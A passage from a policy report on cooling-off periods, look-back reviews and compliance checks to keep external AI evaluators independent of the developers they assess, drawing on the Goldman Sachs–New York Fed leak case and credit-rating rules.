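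In effect, people could move easily from industry into evaluation but could not quickly go back. Someone could leave Google DeepMind to evaluate a model for the Commission, but then could not return for a year, even if the appointment lasted only three weeks. The proposal provides no pay for that year. The Commission left the employment ban out of the final regulation.

California came closer to adopting a cooling-off period. AB 1405, a bill introduced in February 2025 to register AI auditors, originally barred them from accepting a job with a company within 12 months of completing an audit of it. The ban was meant "to prevent possible collusion", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). It was still in the bill in March 2026, but legislators removed it before the bill became law in September.

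The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only forbids individuals to seek, negotiate or accept a job with the audited company "while participating in the audit", so an auditor could apply for one as soon as they finish. Legislators kept a rule that an audit firm may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The law applies to audits needed for compliance with state law, and registration becomes compulsory in 2029, so it probably doesn't cover METR's current work at Anthropic.

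### Who is covered

A rule could cover the leader of an assessment, everyone who worked on it, or people who did certain kinds of work. Covering only leaders imposes little burden, but organisations could get around the rule by changing job titles. Covering everyone is simple and hard to evade, but it would also stop the engineer who set up the servers from joining the assessed company during the cooling-off period.

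A cooling-off period makes more sense for people who decided, wrote or approved a conclusion, or who negotiated redactions, because favouritism is most likely and hardest to detect in those decisions. An evaluator who only looks for technical flaws may improve their job prospects by finding more of them, and a waiting period would weaken that incentive. But the rule would cover someone who works alone and reports their own findings, as METR's tester did in March.

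*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal led by the research institute AVERI, makes a similar distinction for people moving from companies to auditors. It recommends cooling-off periods in both directions but doesn't set a length. If a long wait would exclude too many people, it suggests that recent company employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but not as lead auditors. It acknowledges that a lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor who does the real work, and suggests requiring lead auditors to sign their findings. For the same reason, a rule on later jobs should apply to whoever wrote the conclusions, whatever their title.

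AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) records that the deleted Californian ban applied to an "enrolled AI auditor", which could be a person, a partnership or a corporation. If METR had enrolled as an organisation, a METR employee could have argued that the ban applied to METR and not to her. The final law avoids this problem by referring to "an individual conducting a covered AI audit".

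### Which employers

The narrowest rule would bar evaluators only from joining the developer they assessed, since that is the company they would have most reason to please. Charnock and colleagues would also consider including its competitors, and Uuk would include every provider of general-purpose models. A wider ban protects trade secrets better and also covers evaluators who are harsh on one company to please another.

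But a wider ban could keep an evaluator out of the whole frontier industry for a year. Uuk's version might also hurt evaluation organisations, because his list of ties includes computing access and METR relies on free model usage from developers. Read literally, the proposal could stop METR from arranging access to a new developer's models for a year after it worked for the Commission. A rule that borrows this wording should limit "other ties" to ones that benefit an individual.

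For most assessments, it is probably enough to bar evaluators only from joining the developer they assessed, with confidentiality terms to protect its secrets. The ban should cover the developer's whole corporate group, so that an evaluator of Google DeepMind can't spend the cooling-off year at Waymo. Disclosure rules can cover employers that the ban doesn't. Bak-Coleman notes that American heart-disease guidelines treat a tie to the maker of a competing product as relevant. An evaluator's report could similarly disclose job talks with a rival of the assessed developer.

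### Which jobs

European rules for auditors and rating analysts mainly bar them from senior posts. A similar rule for AI evaluators would not cover most of the research and engineering jobs they take. A ban on all paid work for the assessed company would be simpler and would cover both these jobs and consultancy.

Exempting safety jobs might let former evaluators improve a developer's precautions, but the exemption would cover nearly everyone, because most evaluators who join a developer would probably do safety work. Safety jobs are also the ones an evaluator is most likely to have in mind while writing a report.

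A drafter could instead allow any job but forbid the former evaluator to deal with their old organisation on the developer's behalf. This restricts the evaluator very little and protects former colleagues from pressure. But it leaves the job just as tempting, so it works better alongside a ban on employment than in place of one.

### How long

In the earlier illustration, a senior evaluator could expect to gain $100,000 by softening a finding, twice the expected loss of $50,000. The gain came from a five-percentage-point increase in the chance of a job worth an extra $2 million over five years. A cooling-off period makes that job worth less to the evaluator because the higher pay starts later and the developer may withdraw the offer in the meantime.

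Suppose that a one-year wait costs the evaluator $500,000. Of this, $400,000 is the extra pay for that year, and $100,000 is an allowance for later raises also arriving a year late. Suppose too that she earns her old salary during the wait, and that the offer has a 60% chance of surviving it. The value of the job is then

**V = 0.6 × ($2.0 million − $0.5 million) = $0.9 million**

and the expected gain from softening is *qV* = 0.05 × $0.9 million = $45,000. That is below $50,000, so softening no longer pays.

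A six-month wait costs the evaluator half as much as a year-long one. If the risk of losing the offer is constant through the year, the offer has about a 77% chance of lasting six months, because 0.77 × 0.77 is roughly 0.6, the chance of it lasting the full year. The evaluator's expected gain is then about $68,000, so a six-month wait would not deter them. On these assumptions, the shortest wait that deters the evaluator is about ten and a half months.

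| Wait | Chance the offer survives | Value of the job (*V*) | Expected gain (*qV*) | Does softening still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $2.0 million | $100,000 | Yes |
| 6 months, old salary | 77% | $1.36 million | $68,000 | Yes |
| 12 months, old salary | 60% | $0.9 million | $45,000 | No |
| 12 months, developer's salary | 60% | $1.2 million | $60,000 | Yes |
| 24 months, old salary | 36% | $0.36 million | $18,000 | No |

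All of these inputs are invented except the pay gap, and small changes reverse the result. A one-year wait no longer deters the evaluator if softening raises the chance of an offer by six percentage points instead of five, if the offer has a 70% chance of surviving, or if the chance of detection is 8% instead of 10%. The $2 million also leaves out shares. If shares doubled both the value of the job and the cost of waiting, softening would still bring an expected gain of $90,000 with a one-year wait, and deterring the evaluator would take about 20 months. At the bottom of the two pay ranges, the evaluator would not gain from softening even without a wait.

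So the calculation suggests that six months is too short for senior people unless developers withdraw offers quickly, but it can't show that 12 months is the right length. A year has the practical advantage of matching Uuk's proposal, the deleted Californian ban and the American rule for bank examiners.

The certainty of the offer matters about as much as the length of the wait. If the developer could sign a contract now for a job starting in a year, the offer would be certain to last through the wait, so the expected gain would be $75,000 and the evaluator would again profit from softening the assessment. A rule should therefore ban agreeing to a job during the wait as well as starting one.

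A wait also weakens the incentive to do honest work. An evaluator whose thoroughness improves her chances of a job stands to lose $100,000 in prospects by softening a finding. With a one-year wait, she would lose only $45,000. This is another reason to exempt people whose work is purely technical.

### When the clock starts

The cooling-off period could start when the evaluator leaves their organisation, when the report comes out, or when they stop working on the assessment. METR's team finished its work at Anthropic on October 29, 2026. If a team member resigned in May 2027, a 12-month period would last until May 2028 if counted from the resignation, or until October 29, 2027 if counted from the end of the work. In the second case, the evaluator could spend the first part of the period on other METR projects.

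Starting the cooling-off period when an evaluator leaves their job is easier to verify, and it takes account of friendships with the developer's staff that continue after the assessment. But it penalises people for staying in evaluation. Starting it when the report is published would let a developer lengthen someone's wait by delaying the report. Starting it when the person finishes their own work on the assessment seems fairest, as long as "work" includes negotiating redactions.

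The deleted Californian ban ran from "completing" an audit, which is ambiguous if someone quits halfway through. It would fit embedded evaluators even less well, because Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, which have no completion date. A similar problem could arise under the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress that would require assessments every six months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A 12-month cooling-off period would restart each time an evaluator worked on another round. That is reasonable, but evaluation organisations should tell people about the restart before they join the second round.

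### Who pays

An unpaid wait is the strongest deterrent, but it also punishes evaluators who never softened an evaluation, and it is easier for those with savings. The calculation above assumed that the evaluator keeps earning her old salary, so paying her that salary during the wait preserves the deterrent.

If the developer pays her at its own rate during the waiting year, as if she had already joined, and counts the year towards later raises, the $500,000 cost disappears. *V* is then 0.6 × $2 million, or $1.2 million, and the expected gain is $60,000. A signing bonus of $500,000 at the end of the wait would have the same effect. The rule should therefore forbid the developer from compensating anyone for waiting, whatever it calls the payment.

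That leaves the evaluation organisation, or a fund that supports it, to pay the evaluator's old salary. The cost depends on when the wait starts. If it starts at the end of the assessment, many people will spend most of it still working for the organisation, which then only has to pay for any idle months after they leave. A small organisation may still need help with the cost and should arrange it before adopting the rule. An evaluator who takes another job during the wait doesn't need the payment.

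### What exceptions to allow

A one-year cooling-off period should exempt people who spent only a few hours advising on an assessment and people who lose their jobs because their organisation runs out of money. Further exceptions are risky, because developers will most want to hire the people whose moves look worst.

The developer shouldn't decide whether to grant a waiver, and the evaluator's manager may be too close to them to refuse one, so an outside reviewer would be better. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that anyone departing from its safeguards should justify the decision and disclose it prominently, which is a sensible condition for waivers too.

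Staff who took their jobs before the rule existed also deserve fair notice. A drafter could copy Uuk's transitional period and delay the ban on later jobs until 2028, but this would exempt the first generation of embedded evaluators, whose conduct may set the pattern for later ones. Applying the rule to all new assessments but none already under way would be fair without such a long delay.

### Making it enforceable

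A cooling-off period in an evaluator's employment contract would probably be void in California. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court broadly interpreted section 16600, the law against restraints on employment. The case concerned an accountant whose contract restricted his work for some of his old firm's clients, and the court refused to make an exception for narrow restraints. Since 2024, California employers have also risked being sued for putting a void restraint in a contract. English courts are more willing to enforce reasonable restraints, so an organisation would have a better chance of enforcing a cooling-off period for staff in London. It would still have to show that the restraint protects a legitimate interest, and a reputation for independence would be an unusual one.

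A promise by the developer avoids some of this, because it restricts only the company's hiring and leaves the evaluator free to work anywhere else. But if the promise is in a contract with the evaluation organisation, it is a no-hire agreement, and a California appeal court refused to enforce one in *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007). That agreement stopped a client from hiring any of a consultancy's staff, including people who had never worked for that client. The court did not decide whether a narrower clause would be enforceable, but a promise that covers only the people who wrote an assessment has a better chance.

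Developers face the most risk under competition law when they act together. In 2010, the US Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other technology companies over agreements not to approach one another's employees. If today's developers agreed not to hire METR's staff for a year, they could face a similar case, even if their reasons were good. This part of the law targets agreements, so a developer that decides on its own not to hire its recent evaluators takes much less risk. For the same reason, a ban on joining competitors probably has to come from a legislature.

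| Route | Who is bound | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's employment contract | The evaluator | Probably void in California |
| Contract between developer and evaluation organisation | The developer | Must be narrow to survive competition and employment law |
| Developer's published commitment | The developer | The developer can withdraw it |
| Condition of an appointment or licence | The expert or the licensed organisation | Covers only assessments that need one |
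| Statute | Whoever the law names | Slow, and California has already rejected a ban |

A statute is the strongest option because it can override other state laws. The deleted Californian ban began "Notwithstanding Chapter 1 (commencing with Section 16600)", which would have removed the main legal obstacle. The final AB 1405 lets the state's Government Operations Agency adopt further independence standards for registered auditors. The agency might use that power to revive the ban, but a regulation without the override could be challenged under section 16600.

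Several other laws could make a ban a condition of official approval. Kalkar and colleagues report that a second California law, SB 813, will let evaluation organisations apply for a state designation if they show expertise and independence. Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five such organisations, and the FRONTIER AI Act would license them through the Commerce Department. The licensing body could require applicants to show how they handle evaluators' later employment. However, SB 813 doesn't oblige developers to use a designated evaluator, so strict conditions might lead developers to choose one without a designation.

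The EU's AI Office could take a gentler approach by giving a better independence score to organisations with a rule on later jobs. It is developing a system for scoring the external evaluators whom developers hire under the code of practice, and discussed it with experts from 19 organisations at a workshop in July. The European Commission's announcement of the workshop report says that these evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Better scores wouldn't fill the gap that Uuk identified, because the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) excluded the Commission's own appointed experts from the workshop's scope. The Commission could try to include a 12-month undertaking in those experts' terms of appointment.

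Until a legislature acts, a published commitment by each developer is the most practical choice, because it needs no new law and the company knows whom it employs. Anthropic and OpenAI both want credit for admitting independent evaluators, so they have some reason to keep such a promise. But a developer could drop it when it wants to hire a particular person, so the commitment should require notice before any change.

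### Would it drive evaluators away?

The most serious objection to a cooling-off period is that it could make evaluators harder to recruit. Few people can do this work, and some of them may never start if a rule closes off the best-paid jobs in the field. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge both this risk and the restriction on careers. The leaders of METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, for example, would have lost four possible employers for a year.

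The deterrence calculation also gives a rough idea of this cost, since a wait makes the job less valuable to honest evaluators too. If a one-year wait cuts *V* from $2 million to $0.9 million, someone who would have moved to a developer loses $1.1 million. A senior researcher who puts the chance of such a move at one in five would lose an expected $220,000. That is $55,000 a year over four years at an evaluation organisation, or about an eighth of METR's top advertised salary early this year. METR could perhaps afford to raise senior pay by that much, but the UK AI Security Institute probably couldn't. The raise would also make a developer's offer less tempting.

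The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, raised a broader version of this worry with California legislators, telling them that AI auditing was immature and short of resources. It was objecting to compulsory audits, not specifically to the employment ban. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) that many auditing firms already existed, largely because New York City had required audits of software used in hiring. This shows that a legal requirement can create auditors. But checking a hiring tool for bias is very different from finding a hole in a developer's monitoring of its AI agents, so the example is weak evidence about frontier evaluation.

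A better reply is to apply the rule to fewer people. If two people in a team of six decide on the conclusions and negotiate the redactions, the other four can join the developer as soon as they like, provided they stepped aside during any job talks. Paying evaluators during the wait also helps, because they would otherwise go a year without income. Uuk adds that the European Commission should help increase the supply of evaluators through training and dedicated funding. That would take years, but it would make every independence rule less burdensome.

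Recusal does nothing about an evaluator who quietly plans to apply to the company after the report comes out. For the people who write the conclusions, that gap seems big enough to justify a wait. Some people would prefer to rely on recusal alone, as California now does. It is cheap, and it removes people from an assessment when their conflict is most acute. Charnock and colleagues also expect proportionate disclosure and management of conflicts to be especially important while the field is so small. If an organisation can't pay evaluators during the wait, recusal and a thorough review by a colleague may be better than an unpaid ban that leaves it without experienced staff.

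### A model clause

AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, as Bak-Coleman points out, while the conflict-of-interest policy that many medical journals follow takes about one. A cooling-off clause can be short too. This one is a public commitment by a developer:

> 1. This commitment covers anyone who decided, wrote or approved a conclusion in an outside assessment of [developer], or negotiated redactions to it.
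> 2. For 12 months after a covered person last did such work, [developer] and its corporate group will not employ them, pay them directly, or agree to do either later. This ban includes hiring them through a contractor or by buying their employer.
> 3. [Developer] will not compensate anyone for the wait, during it or afterwards.
> 4. For 24 months after working on an assessment, no former evaluator will represent [developer] in dealings with their old organisation.
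> 5. An outside reviewer may shorten the 12 months for someone who played a minor part in the assessment or lost their job involuntarily. [Developer] will publish the reasons before the person starts work.
> 6. This commitment applies to assessments that begin after [date]. [Developer] will give 12 months' public notice before weakening it, and no change will affect an assessment that has already begun.

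The opening paragraph defines covered people by what they did, so a change of job title doesn't affect whether they are covered. The evaluation organisation should give the developer a list of covered people when the assessment ends, and tell each of them that they are on it.

The 12-month ban runs from each person's last day of relevant work. It also bars them from signing a contract for a later start, because an assured job would remove most of the deterrent. The clause on buying an employer covers cases like OpenAI's reported interest in Goodfire. OpenAI could still buy an organisation that had assessed it, but the covered staff would have to stay outside the company until their 12 months were over.

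The third paragraph prevents signing bonuses and back pay from offsetting the cost of the wait. It lets the evaluation organisation pay the person's old salary, and the organisation should promise in its staff policy to do so or to provide other work. The policy should also require any team member in job talks to recuse themselves, even if the 12-month ban doesn't cover them.

The restriction on dealing with former colleagues applies to the whole team, because even a junior tester may have close friends at the old organisation. It can last longer than the employment ban because it limits only one part of a new job. A former METR researcher at Anthropic could work on monitoring from the first day but could not negotiate with METR about what to redact.

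Under the paragraph on exceptions, the company that wants to hire the evaluator does not decide whether an exception applies. The two grounds are deliberately narrow and exclude the developer's urgent need for the evaluator's skills, because a developer could claim that need in almost every case.

The last paragraph gives people notice of the rule before they accept an assignment and stops the developer from dropping the rule to hire someone who has just assessed the company. A legislature that adopted the clause would replace this paragraph with a start date, a penalty and, in California, an explicit override of section 16600.

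## Checking compliance after an evaluator has moved

A written restriction does little unless someone checks what the former evaluator does in the new job. When Goldman Sachs hired Rohit Bansal, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, it knew he had signed a restriction on his later work. On his first day, in July 2014, a manager asked him to join an internal call about a bank he had supervised.

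### The Goldman Sachs case

Bansal had worked at the New York Fed from 2007 to March 2014, according to Courthouse News, and had been the lead examiner of a mid-sized New York bank. The fullest account of what followed is the Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021), in which an administrative law judge separated the agreed facts from the disputed ones and called the bank Bank A. The one-year ban for senior examiners stopped Bansal from taking pay from Bank A but let him work for Goldman, which was advising Bank A on a possible merger.

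It was less clear whether he could work on that advice. Goldman's outside lawyers concluded that he could, as long as he did not deal with Bank A directly. New York's financial regulator later disagreed. American Banker's *Goldman Agrees to Pay $50M to Settle N.Y. Fed Leak Case* reports that the regulator held that the notice Goldman received had barred him from any matter related to the bank until early 2015.

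Bansal also received confidential documents from Jason Gross, a friend who still worked at the New York Fed. Gross sent them to Bansal's personal email address, and Bansal forwarded them to his Goldman account. The regulator counted about 35 documents on some 20 occasions.

In August, Bansal emailed Joseph Jiampietro, the managing director who oversaw his work, part of an unpublished Federal Reserve framework for examining banks' risk management. Bansal called it "highly confidential" and asked Jiampietro not to distribute it. Three days later, material from it appeared in a Goldman presentation to another bank. Jiampietro said he had never opened the attachments, but he had approved a draft of the presentation that contained the material.

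On September 23, after dinner with former colleagues from the Fed, Bansal told Jiampietro that regulators would not raise their confidential rating of Bank A's management. The bank was due to hear this the next day. The two men spoke by phone for ten minutes. Within a minute of hanging up, Jiampietro called Bank A's chief financial officer and talked for an hour. He denied passing on the rating, but the judge did not find his denial credible. The next day, Jiampietro shared the rating with colleagues at Goldman.

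Three days after the phone calls, Bansal sent another confidential document to colleagues during a conference call. A Goldman partner recognised what it was and told the compliance department. Its investigators then learned of more such documents in a pile on Jiampietro's desk. Goldman fired both men on October 3, less than 11 weeks after Bansal had started, and reported the matter to the authorities.

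Goldman paid New York $50 million in October 2015. It also agreed that for three years it would take no new consulting work that required the state regulator's permission to see confidential information. In August 2016 it paid another $36.3 million under the Federal Reserve Board's *Order to Cease and Desist*, which also required annual training and monitoring of staff email. Bansal pleaded guilty to misappropriating government property and accepted a ban from banking. Jiampietro fought his case for more than five years, until the Federal Reserve Board (2022) announced that he had agreed to a permanent ban.

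### Why the controls failed

Goldman and the New York Fed had several controls that should have prevented this:

| Control | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| One-year restriction on Bansal | Goldman's lawyers read it narrowly, and he worked on Bank A from his first day |
| Goldman's policy against using a previous employer's materials | Bansal forwarded documents from his personal email for about two months before anyone reported him |
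| Client letters acknowledging that Goldman could not receive supervisory information without permission | Jiampietro signed them, but said nobody had trained him to recognise such information |
| Supervision by a senior manager | Jiampietro received the documents and did not report them |
| The New York Fed's confidentiality rules | Gross broke them repeatedly |

The biggest weakness was that Goldman relied on Jiampietro to supervise Bansal, whose information helped him. The Federal Reserve Board alleged that Jiampietro's pay depended partly on the revenue from his advice to banks, and that he had asked Bansal about supervisory matters while Goldman was still interviewing Bansal. An AI developer should therefore have someone outside the hiring team check a former evaluator's compliance, starting before the first interview.

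The Federal Reserve also criticised Goldman for failing to monitor email for confidential documents. Al Saikali, a data-security lawyer, called that standard "virtually impossible" to meet, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Saikali Examines Goldman Sachs' $36M Fine Over Alleged Internal Data Misuse* (2016). He is probably right that no company can catch every such document, but Goldman could have searched for messages that one new employee forwarded from a personal account. That search would have been much smaller and would probably have found the documents in this case.

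Closing Bansal's access to the Fed's systems did not stop the leak, because Gross still had access. An evaluation organisation should tell its remaining staff when a colleague joins a developer, and remind them what they can no longer share with that person.

### When an evaluator accepts a job

An evaluator who accepts a job offer from a developer should tell her evaluation organisation's conflicts officer the same day. She should have stepped aside from any assessment of that developer when job talks began. The organisation then notifies the other developers whose confidential information she has seen, and notes her move in the reports it affects.

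That day, the organisation should close her accounts, remove her from shared chat channels, and end any access she has to developers' systems. She should return her laptop and paper notes and confirm that her personal email contains no work files. If she was embedded at her new employer, the developer should create a new account for her when she starts, because converting the old one could give the developer access to her team's drafts and private messages.

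Before the evaluator starts, she, her new manager and someone from the developer's legal or compliance staff should sign a short document that sets out what she may not do. The document has to settle whether she can work behind the scenes, a question Goldman's lawyers answered generously. It should forbid her to write the developer's arguments for a colleague to present, and name a person outside the developer to decide unclear cases.

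The organisation should then re-examine her past assessments of the developer, in what is known as a look-back review.

### The look-back rule for rating agencies

Section 932 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires American credit rating agencies to carry out look-back reviews. The U.S. Code's *§ 78o–7* requires a review if a former employee of the agency now works for a company it rates, or for the issuer, underwriter or sponsor of a security it rates. The person must also have helped determine the relevant ratings during the year before a rating action, such as an upgrade. Helping "in any capacity" is enough, so the rule covers junior analysts.

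The one-year period ends on the date of the rating action, not the date the analyst resigns. Suppose an analyst last worked on a company's rating on March 1, 2026, and then joined the company. The agency would have to carry out a review if it acted on the rating on February 15, 2027, but not if it acted on March 15. The rule can therefore cover ratings issued after the analyst has left, which may still depend on the analyst's work.

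The agency first has to determine whether the person's conflict of interest influenced the rating. If it did, SEC Rule 17g-8(c), in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Policies, procedures, and internal controls* (2020), requires three further steps:

1. The agency promptly decides whether it must revise the current rating to remove the influence.
2. It promptly publishes a revised rating or confirms the existing one, with an explanation.
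3. If it has done neither within 15 calendar days of discovering the influence, it publicly places the rating on watch and gives the reason.

The SEC proposed that agencies put the rating on watch immediately, but changed this after public comments. The final version gives an agency time to confirm a sound rating without first alarming investors.

A separate duty to report job moves covers more people. The SEC's *NRSRO Employment Transition Report* explains that a rating agency must report when certain people who worked for it in the previous five years join a company it has rated in the past 12 months. The duty covers former senior officers, people who helped to rate that company, and anyone who supervised them. An analyst who rated a company in 2023, left the agency that year and joined the company in 2027 could trigger a report but no review. Agencies must report moves they could reasonably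 be expected to know about, so they can't avoid the duty by not asking. The SEC publishes the reports.

Look-back reviews depend on good records. Credit rating agencies must keep the names of certain people who took part in each rating, the records behind it and the related communications, according to the SEC's *2020 Summary Report on Commission Staff's Examinations* (2020). SEC staff examine every agency at least once a year and must check its policies on jobs that former employees take.

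### Looking back at an AI assessment

A credit rating stays in force until the agency changes it, but an AI evaluation describes a model at one point in time. By the time an evaluator joins the developer, a newer model may have replaced the one she tested. A look-back review of her work is still useful because the developer may have kept the same safeguards, and the next evaluation team may rely on her report.

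Even without the model, a reviewer can recheck much of the work:

- The logs show what the model did in each test. A second evaluator can score a sample without seeing the original scores.
- The test plan shows which tests the evaluator dropped or cut short, and the reviewer can ask colleagues why.
- Successive drafts show who softened a conclusion, and whether that happened after the first contact about a job.
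- The developer's redaction requests show which cuts the evaluator accepted without objecting.

If an important test was left out, the reviewer needs the original model to run it. The access agreement should require the developer to keep the tested version for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and let a reviewer use it. The reviewer will also need special permission inside the evaluation organisation. At METR, only the researchers working on a model's evaluation can see what the model wrote, and they keep the code for each evaluation in a separate, secret copy. These restrictions protect developers' secrets but also shut out a colleague who checks the work later.

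Rating agencies have to determine whether a conflict of interest influenced the result, which is hard if the bias was unconscious. An AI reviewer could instead ask whether a fresh evaluator would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. If not, the organisation should correct the report without having to prove why the first evaluator got it wrong.

Reviews should cover at least the evaluator's last 12 months of work on the developer, since several studies found that analysts' judgments changed in their final year. They should also cover her assessments of its direct competitors, in case she was unusually hard on them. If a review takes one day for every three days of original work, a working year of about 220 days would take more than 70 days to check. Few evaluation organisations could spare that much time, so the reviewer should start with overall risk judgments and redactions,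 and continue only if those look wrong.

The SEC's 15-day limit would also work for AI evaluations. An organisation that finds a problem could have 15 days to correct or confirm its conclusion. If it needed longer, it would have to mark the report as under review. If nobody can recheck the conclusion because the model is no longer available, the organisation should say so and test the same point on the current model. The American look-back provisions don't require an agency to publish a review that finds no influence, but AI evaluators should publish such reviews because outsiders can seldom check the original findings.

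### Protecting rival developers' secrets

METR's published measures limit which rivals' secrets an evaluator can take to a new employer. METR uses codenames, separates projects, restricts most of its services to approved devices, and records activity on most of its platforms.

METR also trains new staff to respond to sensitive questions through live mock questioning. It would make sense to repeat this training when someone leaves for a developer, because new colleagues may innocently ask about rivals. METR warns in its policy that confirming you don't have access to something can itself reveal information. If a former evaluator talks freely about OpenAI but goes quiet when someone mentions Google DeepMind, her colleagues can guess whose unreleased model she has seen. She should therefore refuse all questions about rivals' non-public work in the same way.

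Written limits on a former evaluator's new job can also reveal confidential information, because a list of the secrets she must not use would show her new employer what those secrets are about. The evaluation organisation should keep the detailed list and give the employer only a broad restriction, for example that she may not help it predict competitors' releases or copy their security measures. The restriction can end when the information becomes public or out of date.

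### Signs of evasion

Someone who wants to get around a cooling-off period has several ways to do it:

| Method | Sign | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting through another firm | The firm advises the developer, and the former evaluator has an account or a visitor's badge there | The firm's client list; the developer's supplier and access records |
| A job at an affiliate or investor | She works on the developer's projects or reports to one of its managers | Project lists and reporting lines |
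| A delayed start | She joins just after the ban ends, under a contract signed before then | The offer letter and the date her shares begin to vest |
| An unwritten promise | She resigns without another job and is hired with little or no interviewing when the ban ends | The hiring file and the date of first contact |
| Work behind the scenes | Her comments appear in documents prepared for her old organisation | Document histories and meeting invitations |

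None of these signs proves a breach. People take time off between jobs, and a developer may not need to interview someone who spent months working in its office. Jobs at a developer's investors are particularly hard to judge because some investors are very large companies. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, for example, but it would be unreasonable to ban an evaluator of Anthropic from every job at Amazon, so it is better to check what she does there.

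Unwritten job promises are the hardest to detect. The evaluator and the hiring manager could each sign a statement giving the date they first discussed a job. They could still lie, but a false date is easier to prove than a verbal promise because an old message may contradict it. Hiring patterns can also suggest earlier promises. If three of the last four people to leave an evaluation team joined the same developer within weeks of their bans ending, someone should ask when they first heard about the jobs.

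### Who can enforce the rules

The evaluation organisation has the most to lose from a breach but little power over an evaluator who has left. If it is paying her during the cooling-off period, it can stop the payments. It can also correct or withdraw her reports, refuse to deal with her, and sue if she reveals confidential information.

The developer can do much more, because it controls her accounts and can move her to other work or dismiss her, as Goldman dismissed Bansal within a week of discovering the leak. But the developer may also benefit from the breach, so someone outside the company should check its compliance each year. Embedded evaluators from another organisation could do this, since they already have access to the company. A rival whose secrets have leaked has a strong reason to act and could sue, but it may not find out about the leak.

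A standards body such as the AI Evaluator Forum could require its members to report moves and publish look-back reviews, and expel those that don't. That would put pressure on evaluation organisations but not on developers. The forum's members would also be judging one another, and many of them know each other.

Regulators have the strongest sanctions. The SEC can suspend a rating agency's registration for up to 12 months or revoke it, and can bar individuals from the business. No American regulator has similar power over private AI evaluators yet. Legislators who grant that power should be careful about suspensions, because suspending an evaluator might benefit a developer that wanted less scrutiny. New York's settlement with Goldman is a better model, because it restricted the kind of business that had benefited from the leak. If a developer broke the rules, a regulator could similarly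 ban it for three years from hiring anyone who had assessed it, while requiring it to keep giving evaluators access.
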